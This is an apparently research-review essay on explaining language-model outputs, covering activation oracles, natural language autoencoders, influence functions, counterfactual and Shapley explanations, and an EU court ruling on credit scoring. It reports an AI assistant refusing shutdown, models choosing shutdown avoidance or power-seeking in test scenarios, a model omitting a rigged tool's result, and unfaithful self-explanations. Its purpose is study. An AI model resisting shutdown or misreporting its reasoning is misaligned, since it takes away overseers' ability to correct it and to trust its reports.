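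An oracle can reconstruct the prompt from the activity and answer from that text alone, which makes oracles hard to evaluate, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested theirs on facts that a model had learned in training but that did not appear in the prompt. One test used 20 models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that looked inside the models.

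Another test used models trained on made-up biographies of 100 people. The oracle received only a model's activity from the prompt "My name is" and a name, then answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food. It got about 14 percent right for open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models answered more than 80 percent correctly when asked directly, but the activity given to the oracle may not have contained all of this knowledge.

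These results are good evidence that oracles can read real information, but they give little reason to trust any single answer. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess wrongly because they were not trained to express doubt. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail to detect particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

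In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain a model's activity without asking a question. One model writes a description of the activity at a single token, and another tries to recreate the activity from that description. The researchers train the two together to make the recreated activity as close as possible to the original. For three Claude models, the descriptions preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activity.

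One of their cases also involves arithmetic. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a problem with the answer 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the tool, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's 92. Unlike in the 36 + 59 case, the verbal account matched the graph.

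The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. When Claude was about to write the second line of a couplet, the description suggested that Claude planned to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse" instead, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

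But the descriptions often include invented details about the prompt, and further training did not make these rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes that recur across several tokens than on single claims.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training rewards the wrong thing, because a description scores well if it identifies the activity, even if it is wrong about what the activity does. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to recreate the activity. A description that mentioned the same words but claimed the model was estimating the reader's social class could score just as well, provided the new wording did not change the recreated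 activity much.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a related system's descriptions picked out the right activity from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. The system's developer, Chalnev, took this mostly as confirmation that it could convert activity to text and back, "not that the descriptions are good".

Interventions can test what a state does, but they may not settle what kind of state it is. In one experiment, Claude usually gave even numbers when its instructions implied a reward for them, although the user had asked for an odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of the model's state and steered the model with the difference between the two versions, and it gave odd numbers much more often. They read this as evidence about the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the state could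 equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment supports the claim that the state affected the choice, but it doesn't show that the state was a belief.

People's explanations have the same weakness. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing the one they had rejected. The experimenters had recorded the original choices, so they knew these explanations were wrong. There is usually no such record of a model's hidden motives, which are what safety researchers most want the descriptions to reveal.

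### Does a good account have to name a mechanism?

Šekrst and Geld require a model's report to be about one of the model's states and to be caused by that state. They also want researchers to test the report's claims by changing the state and observing the model. The reply about carrying sounds plausible but fails these requirements, because the graph contains no carried 1 that could have caused the reply or that a researcher could change.

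A causal link between a model's internal activity and its description of that activity is not enough, because the activity can cause an inaccurate description. If someone only wants to know whether a hint affected the answer, a correct prediction can be enough, even if it came from studying similar questions. The causal link matters more when nobody can test the prediction, because it gives people a reason to trust the description.

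Whether the account must name a mechanism depends on the question. "Without the hint, I would have answered C" explains why a model chose A rather than C without mentioning anything inside the network, and anyone with access to the model can check it by removing the hint. "How did you get 95?", taken literally, asks for the steps. "I estimated about 92 and knew that it ended in 5" would be a good answer, even though it leaves out the features and weights.

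Neither answer has to describe something that recurs. But people who cannot test an account themselves have to rely on how often the same model's accounts of other outputs have been right (83.4 percent of the time for Qwen on hints). The model's reports then have to be accurate repeatedly, even if each describes a cause that occurred only once.

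## A reply about being shut down: tracing an output to training documents

Most of the explanations so far begin with the prompt. But the weights that turn a prompt into an output come from training, so someone can also ask which training documents made the output more likely. Researchers call this training-data attribution.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic made an early attempt to trace large models' outputs to training documents in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They examined a conversation in which a person told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refused, writing that it enjoyed living and would "prefer to continue existing and learning". The researchers searched the training text of four models, with 810 million to 52 billion weights, for passages that made this reply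 more probable.

### From shared words to shared themes

For the smallest model, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the conversation but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was a news report about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing".

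For the largest model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. The next was about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A separate search, which first selected passages by keyword, also found a quarrel between the body parts of a chronically ill person. These passages have few words in common with the reply, but they share a theme of wanting to keep living or avoid a parting.

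The researchers also translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the same English passages. The passages had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size, which shared words can hardly explain.

These results apply to the reply only indirectly, because the assistant that wrote it was larger than any of the four models and had gone through further training on how to behave, which the study left out. Grosse and colleagues therefore say they explain how such a reply entered a model's "initial repertoire", not why the finished assistant produced it.

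### The question and the formula

An influence function estimates how the probability of an output would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. Retraining the model for every document would answer this directly but cost far too much, so the method estimates the answer from the finished model:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here f is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the reply, and ∇f lists how much f would change if each weight rose slightly. L is the model's loss on the document, which is high when the model predicts the document's tokens badly, and ∇L lists how each weight affects that loss. H, the Hessian, is a table that describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as the weights change. Using its inverse, H⁻¹, makes a document count for less if it would change the weights in ways that sharply raise the loss on the rest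 of the data. The minus sign is there because training moves weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose a model has only one weight. Raising it increases f at a rate of 3 and lowers the document's loss at a rate of 2, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2), or 1.5. If the training set has 1,000 documents, adding another copy of the document raises f by about 1.5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0015.

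A full Hessian for 52 billion weights would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and describes its curvature with much smaller tables. They considered only the weights in the MLP layers and treated attention as fixed. They searched only part of the training text, usually at least 10 million passages, so they probably missed some passages more influential than those they found.

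A deeper problem is that the formula assumes training has reached the one best setting of the weights. Real training stops earlier, and many settings may fit the data equally well. Grosse and colleagues accept that their estimates therefore describe only how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one document better while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. They checked their estimates against that adjustment rather than retraining.

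### Retraining without the documents

Researchers test attributions in two main ways, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They retrain models on reduced data and see whether the attributions predicted the results, or they check whether a method ranks highly the documents already known to support an answer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on language models in most settings. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, got much better results by calculating the influence exactly, working backwards through every step of training. To test the method, they removed random sets of 1 percent of the training examples, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual losses on individual test examples. The correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared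 with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model they had trained further on instructions, while earlier methods did no better than guessing.

Each output needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The predictions also get worse when more of the data is missing. For the language models, the method covered only the further training, so it could not have traced a reply to a novel from the model's original training.

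The same data can produce different models, because training starts from random weights and takes the documents in a random order. Ilyas and Engstrom also distinguish between two questions that earlier work had conflated. The first is how a newly trained model would behave on average without a certain document, and the second is how this particular model would have turned out without it. To answer the second, they keep the starting weights and the order fixed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) address the first in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* by predicting how the whole spread of possible models depends on the data.

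The choice resembles the one between replaying the random draw behind "Blue" and drawing again. The fixed version better fits a question about one reply from one released model, but only a developer who can replay the training can use it. Checking the version that averages over new models also takes many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of 50 removed examples on GPT-2 Small that took 2,550.

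Estimates that take less computation can still identify documents that matter. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and it then gave harmful answers to about 45 percent of a set of mostly unrelated questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the fifth with the highest estimated influence lowered it to about 40 percent, and removing the fifth with the lowest raised it to almost 55. They repeated each test with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order, so luck in training is unlikely to explain the differences. However, the estimates predict a rate across 440 answers, which is easier than predicting a single answer.

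### Documents that support a fact without stating it

Retraining can also show whether highly ranked documents are the ones a person would expect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained a second model on the remaining text. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were presumably the cause. They then checked how many of the removed sentences were among the ten that influence functions ranked highest.

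For sentences like "There are few cars", as many as 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result in the largest model was 30 percent, and for facts it was 35 percent. Many of the other highly ranked sentences were less directly related. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France, and 19 percent mentioned both.

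The method may have picked some of those indirect sentences by mistake, but others may be real causes. The model trained on Wikipedia had learned roughly 660 of the facts that its training text supported. The second model, trained without the sentences that stated those facts, failed to learn 261 of them but still got about 400 right. The filter may have missed some sentences, and a model can guess some answers from related text. Either way, no sentence on the researchers' list was necessary for those 400 answers.

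If two documents could each have taught the model the same thing, asking about them one at a time may make both seem irrelevant. Interchangeable connections cause the same problem in Wu and Barez's circuit search.

### Removing a whole kind of text

For the shutdown reply, it may make more sense to ask about a group of documents than about the scene with Hal. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining power. They used two sets of scenarios and had written the added documents to match only one set.

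| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is direct evidence that writing about AI affects such choices, and supports the general idea behind Grosse and colleagues' result. But the model trained without most discussion of AI still chose the misaligned option in 31 percent of the matched cases, so other text must also contribute, perhaps including stories about people who want to survive. The measured uncertainty covers variation across eight prompt wordings but not chance differences between training runs.

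The effect of a group of documents can also change during later training. After all four models went through the same training in how to behave, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Someone explaining those choices from the original training text alone would have predicted the opposite.

### Matching words is not showing a cause

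Influence functions are slow, and most users have no access to a model's weights or training text. OLMoTrace, a tool for the openly published OLMo models, does a simpler job. It finds the parts of a reply that appear word for word in the training data, searching 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

The tool uses an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow it. For each position in the reply, the tool looks up the words that follow, as in a dictionary, and finds the longest matching passage. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how relevant they seem to the whole conversation. In one example, it traced a calculation in a maths answer to a line showing that there are 210 ways to choose four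 things from ten.

Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the matching documents as causes of the reply. A matching document may have made no difference because hundreds of others taught the model the same thing. A document can also be influential without matching, as the desert story apparently was. Grosse and colleagues found no near-copies of the shutdown reply in the training text they searched. Matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that if someone has renamed the variables in a longer piece of code, OLMoTrace often fails to rank the true source first.

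Even word order can matter. Grosse and colleagues invented the sentence "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff" and estimated how much various training sentences would help a model complete it. Sentences that ended with the name had a strong influence, much stronger than sentences that stated the same fact in nearly the same words but began with the name.

Removing documents gives a more direct comparison. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes retraining small models without the 20, 50 or 100 documents that different methods ranked highest for a generated sentence. In a test of only four sentences, removing the documents chosen by the paper's own gradient-based method lowered the sentence's probability more than removing those chosen by word matching did.

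Matches may also fall outside the part of an answer that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to trace a model's moral judgements, and found 86 percent of the copied tokens in the model's reasoning and about 1 percent in its decision. This is partly to be expected, since a decision may be only a few words long, but it means that matching could seldom explain the judgement itself.

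### The history of a disposition

Training-data attribution explains how a model acquired a disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. It does not trace the steps the model took to produce a particular output. A document stating that Austin is the capital of Texas may help explain why Claude can complete the Dallas prompt, but it could have contributed to the two-step route, the shortcut or both.

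Training documents can still provide clues about how a model produced an output. Grosse and colleagues thought the assistant might have refused to be shut down because it was imitating characters in its training text, or because it was planning to achieve a goal. The most influential passages contained characters who wanted to survive but no elaborate plans, so the researchers favoured imitation. They called this weak evidence, because a model might learn to plan from so many documents that none would rank highly.

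The method also needs a contrast to explain why the model refused rather than agreed. Grosse and colleagues measured what made the refusal more probable, but a passage that taught the model to write polite English would also have made "I consent" more probable. They could have subtracted each passage's influence on "I consent" from its influence on the refusal. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with correct and incorrect sentences, and the method worked poorly for reflexives without the subtraction.

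A list of documents may also fail to form a story. An influence of 0.1 from one added copy of a passage makes a reply about 10.5 percent more probable, and Grosse and colleagues found few values that high. If influences add up, making a reply a thousand times more probable takes at least 69 such passages, or 690 with an influence of 0.01 each. Glennan's narrative of Barthes's death could name each cause, but readers would learn little from a narrative with 690 minor causes.

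Grouping the documents under a description such as "fiction about machines that want to live" makes the explanation understandable again, and researchers can test it by removing the whole group. But the documents may not fit any such description. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, neither the length of an example nor the model's loss on it was a good guide to its influence, and the most influential examples differed from one model to another. The full list could then be accurate and still not help a person explain why the model behaved as it did.

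Tracing an output to training documents does not require a circuit, recurring or otherwise. The particular sequence of documents that shaped a model may have occurred only once. But researchers who say that the scene with Hal contributed to the refusal rely on a general relation between changes in training and changes in behaviour, which applies equally to the desert story and the colonial bishops.

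## A refused phone contract: explaining a score to the person affected

A person turned down by an automated system usually has only the refusal, whereas researchers who trace circuits or training documents have access to the model. EU law gives that person a right to an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the European Union described what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month.

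An Austrian mobile operator refused a phone contract to a woman known in the case as CK, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". When the data protection authority ordered it to explain more, the company went to court and argued that the rest was a trade secret.

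In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that CK had not received enough information. The city of Vienna declined to enforce that ruling, so CK challenged the city's decision in a Vienna court. That court noticed that the information the company had sent CK showed very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refused phone contract had rated her unable to afford €10 a month.

### Neither the formula nor every step

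The Vienna court asked an expert what CK needed. The expert's list included the data about her, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what EU law required.

The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people affected by a fully automated decision a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it.

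The Court rejected the complete arithmetic as an explanation because the law lets CK contest the decision, and she can't do that unless she understands it. The Court added that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. If the company's two assessments of her differed, it also had to explain why.

The ruling covers automated decisions about people in general, and the expert's list of factors, values and ranges suggests that CK's score came from something much simpler than a neural network. But the words "actually applied" set a standard of faithfulness that would be much harder to meet with a large network.

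### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended explanations of this kind eight years earlier, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They also wrote that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but the Court has now rejected that reading.

A counterfactual explanation, in their sense, gives the values that led to a score and other values that would have led to a different one, with everything else unchanged. Ideally the two sets of values differ as little as possible. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. This can help people understand a decision, contest it, or work out what to change before they apply again. Anyone who can rerun the system with altered data can produce such an explanation without looking inside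 the system. If the score involves no random draw, the rerun also avoids the difficulties that sampling caused with "Blue".

Take an invented applicant, Eva, who earns €24,000 a year and has lived at her address for three years. A scoring system gives her one point for each €1,000 of income and four points for each year at the address. It adds ten points for anyone who has both an income of at least €30,000 and at least five years at the address. Eva scores 24 + 12 = 36, and the phone company requires 60. Any of these changes would have been enough:

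| What would have been different | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| An income of €48,000 | 48 + 12 | 60 |
| Nine years at the address | 24 + 36 | 60 |
| An income of €30,000 and five years at the address | 30 + 20 + 10 | 60 |

All three counterfactuals are true, and which change is smallest depends on how one compares years with euros. If an extra year counts as much as €1,000, the smallest change is the six extra years. If a year counts as much as €2,000, it is the combination, and at €10,000 it is the higher income.

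Wachter and colleagues accept that many counterfactuals can fit one decision. They suggest giving people several and considering which facts a person can change. The company still chooses which ones to give. A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), points out that a lender has little motive to give its real reason, since applicants could then make the smallest change needed to be accepted. Eva's phone company could mention only the nine years, which would be true but of little use to her.

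The phrase "with everything else unchanged" can also mislead. If Eva doubles her income by taking a job in another city, her years at the address fall to zero and she scores 48. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes what the system would conclude, not how the world works. They suggest combining changes that tend to go together, such as a new income and a new career.

To explain Eva's refusal, the statement "you would have been accepted with €48,000" only has to be true of that one decision. It is good advice only if the system also works the same way when she applies again. A company that replaces its scoring rule every few months could give accurate explanations that were useless as guidance.

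### Sharing the score among the inputs

Another common approach divides the result among the inputs. Shapley values, which come from game theory, do this by comparing a case with a baseline. Suppose the baseline is a typical customer who earns €32,000 and has lived at the same address for six years. That customer scores 32 + 24 + 10 = 66, so Eva's score is 30 points lower.

To divide the 30 points between the two inputs, we start with the typical customer's data and switch to Eva's one input at a time. We do this in both orders and average each input's effect on the score.

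| Order of switching | Effect of income | Effect of years at the address |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 66 to 48, or −18 | 48 to 36, or −12 |
| Years first | 44 to 36, or −8 | 66 to 44, or −22 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | −13 | −17 |

The order matters because of the bonus. Whichever input changes first is assigned the ten-point loss, and averaging over the two orders splits it equally. The two Shapley values add up to −30, so they account for the whole difference.

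Eva now has one set of numbers instead of three counterfactuals, but only because somebody chose a typical customer as the baseline. If that customer earns €48,000 and, like Eva, has been at the address for three years, the customer scores 60 and the explanation attributes the whole 24-point difference to income. A customer who earns €24,000 and has been at the address for nine years also scores 60, but with that baseline the explanation attributes the whole difference to the years and none to income. Yet more income would have raised Eva's score, and enough of it would have got her the contract.

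One reply is that a baseline is just a contrast. "Why 36 rather than the typical 66?" and "Why 36 rather than the 60 of someone with my income?" are different questions and need different answers. I think this is right but incomplete, because a company would have to tell Eva which comparison its numbers are based on.

The same method works on language models, with the tokens of the prompt as the inputs. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes how to apply it to the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" A model gave "No" a probability of about 36 percent as the first token of its answer. Software deletes or replaces tokens in the question and records how that probability changes, which takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model. Each explanation covers only one token of the answer, so a six-token answer to this eight-token question needs 48 values. Replacing a place name with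 another one, instead of deleting it, keeps the sentence natural but changes the baseline, and therefore what the values mean.

### What attribution scores can't show

Eva may want to use such numbers to predict what would happen if her data changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can fail badly. Their theorem covers any method with two properties, which Shapley values and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, both have:

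- Completeness: the inputs' values add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model simply adds up separate contributions from each input, each input gets the value it would get on its own.

Suppose Eva uses the value for income to judge whether slightly more income would raise or lower her score. Let R be how often her judgement is correct when more income would raise the score, and L how often it is correct when more income would lower it, each measured on the model that gives her the most trouble. Then, if the scoring models can be as flexible as ordinary neural networks:

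R + L ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so in this worst case she can't beat a coin.

The proof relies on the baseline. A flexible model can treat people like Eva differently from people unlike her, including the baseline customers. Changing only how it treats those other people can give Eva's income any attribution, positive or negative, without changing how a small raise would affect her score.

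A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinary networks on eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset, changed one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and measured the effect on the output. They tried to predict from the attribution scores whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were also close to chance on images.

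Attribution is still useful for linear models, because all of these methods recover their behaviour exactly. Eva's scoring system would be linear without the bonus. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with changed inputs. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the cases in which a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels, with no false alarms. A company can test its own scoring system this way, but an applicant can't. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, similarly value an explanation by how much it can improve a particular decision.

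In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula and trained several kinds of model to predict them. All the models had low error, but their Shapley values differed. In the formula, the share of available credit in use mattered slightly more than missed payments (25 against 24). In one of the networks, missed payments mattered more (25.4 against 22.6). Li concludes that people should collect a set of explanations instead of relying on one.

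That is sensible advice for someone who wants to know what makes people creditworthy. It matters less to someone like CK, because each set of values may correctly describe a different model, and only one model scored her. Li judges explanations by how well they match patterns in the data, but the Court asked for the procedure "actually applied".

### What the listener already knows

Eva already knows that she earns €24,000, so a letter telling her this explains nothing unless it also says how income affects her score. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to what the listener already knows. They borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked in asbestos manufacturing needs to be told about the link between asbestos and cancer. If the listener already knows about the link, the explanation is where he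 worked.

They represent a person's knowledge as the set of situations that the person still considers possible. An explanation has to meet four conditions:

1. The fact to be explained is true in all of those situations.
2. Wherever the explanation is true, it is a sufficient cause of the fact.
3. The explanation has no unnecessary parts.
4. The explanation is true in some of the situations and false in others, so the person neither knows it already nor can rule it out.

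Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a forest, and it takes both matches to burn it down. For someone who thinks lightning may have started the fire, "two arsonists dropped matches" is an explanation, but naming only one arsonist isn't enough, because the listener would still ask who the accomplice was. Someone who already knows that only these two could have started the fire, and that it took both, has nothing left to learn, so for that person there is no explanation.

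The definition also allows partial explanations. "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" explains her tan only if it was sunny there. For a listener who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it was, the statement is a partial explanation with a goodness of 0.9.

By the fourth condition, nothing counts as an explanation of Eva's score for an engineer who already knows both her data and the scoring rule. That seems right for a rule with two inputs but wrong for a large network, where someone can know all the numbers and still not see why they lead to the output. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) extends the definition to mathematical facts, where people often know all the premises without seeing what follows from them.

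Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, start from counterfactual explanations and argue that a good one must also take into account how strongly the listener already believes each fact it could mention. Suppose Eva has lived at her address for nine years, but the company's record wrongly shows three. All three counterfactuals are still true of the scoring system, but the one about the address is now by far the most useful, because it depends on the three-year figure, which she would never have guessed. She can have the record corrected and get the contract.

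Mahon and colleagues argue that the outputs of language models are difficult to explain well. A comparison with Eva's case suggests some reasons. Her income and address each clearly affect her score, and she has definite beliefs about both. With a language model, a long prompt contains thousands of tokens, and removing any one of them may change very little. The user probably wrote the prompt, so already knows what it says, but has no prior beliefs about the features and weights inside the model. The explainer may not know what answer the user expected.

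### Can a satisfying explanation be wrong?

Halpern and Pearl's basic definition allows this, since it doesn't require an explanation to be true. They note that this requirement would be easy to add. But it would have to cover the listener's beliefs about the system as well as the facts of the case. "You earn €24,000" is true, and it will satisfy Eva if she assumes that phone companies reject low earners, but as an explanation it would misdescribe a system that ignored income.

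A true counterfactual can still leave a false impression. If Eva hears only that she needed €48,000, she will expect the company to refuse a neighbour who earns €30,000 and has lived there for five years, although the neighbour scores 60. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such predictions to test how well a language model's explanation allows people to infer its output on related inputs. The explanations helped with news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. The test can expose an incomplete explanation, but an explanation can pass it and still get the model's steps wrong. Claude's explanation that it carries the 1, for example, would let people predict its answers to other sums, though Claude doesn't add that way.

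Language models can also produce counterfactuals about themselves. Mayne's *llms dont know their own decision* summarises a 2025 study in which models could not reliably describe good scenarios where they would have decided differently. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the edits larger models propose more often change their own decisions. But one prompting method, which guided the models with rationales, produced edits that were smaller and closer to the reasons people give, though less faithful. An explanation can therefore become more convincing to people while describing the model less accurately.

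Asking a model to explain its decision can also change the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that prompting a model to explain its predictions affects their accuracy.

CK had reason to doubt her explanation only because it contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a low score with the same remark about equal weighting, she probably could not have told whether the remark was true. The Vienna court's expert had proposed listing the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that someone could test whether the stated rule also gave the right results for other people. Because the list could reveal those people's data or the company's trade secrets, the Court of Justice held that the company must give such protected information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.
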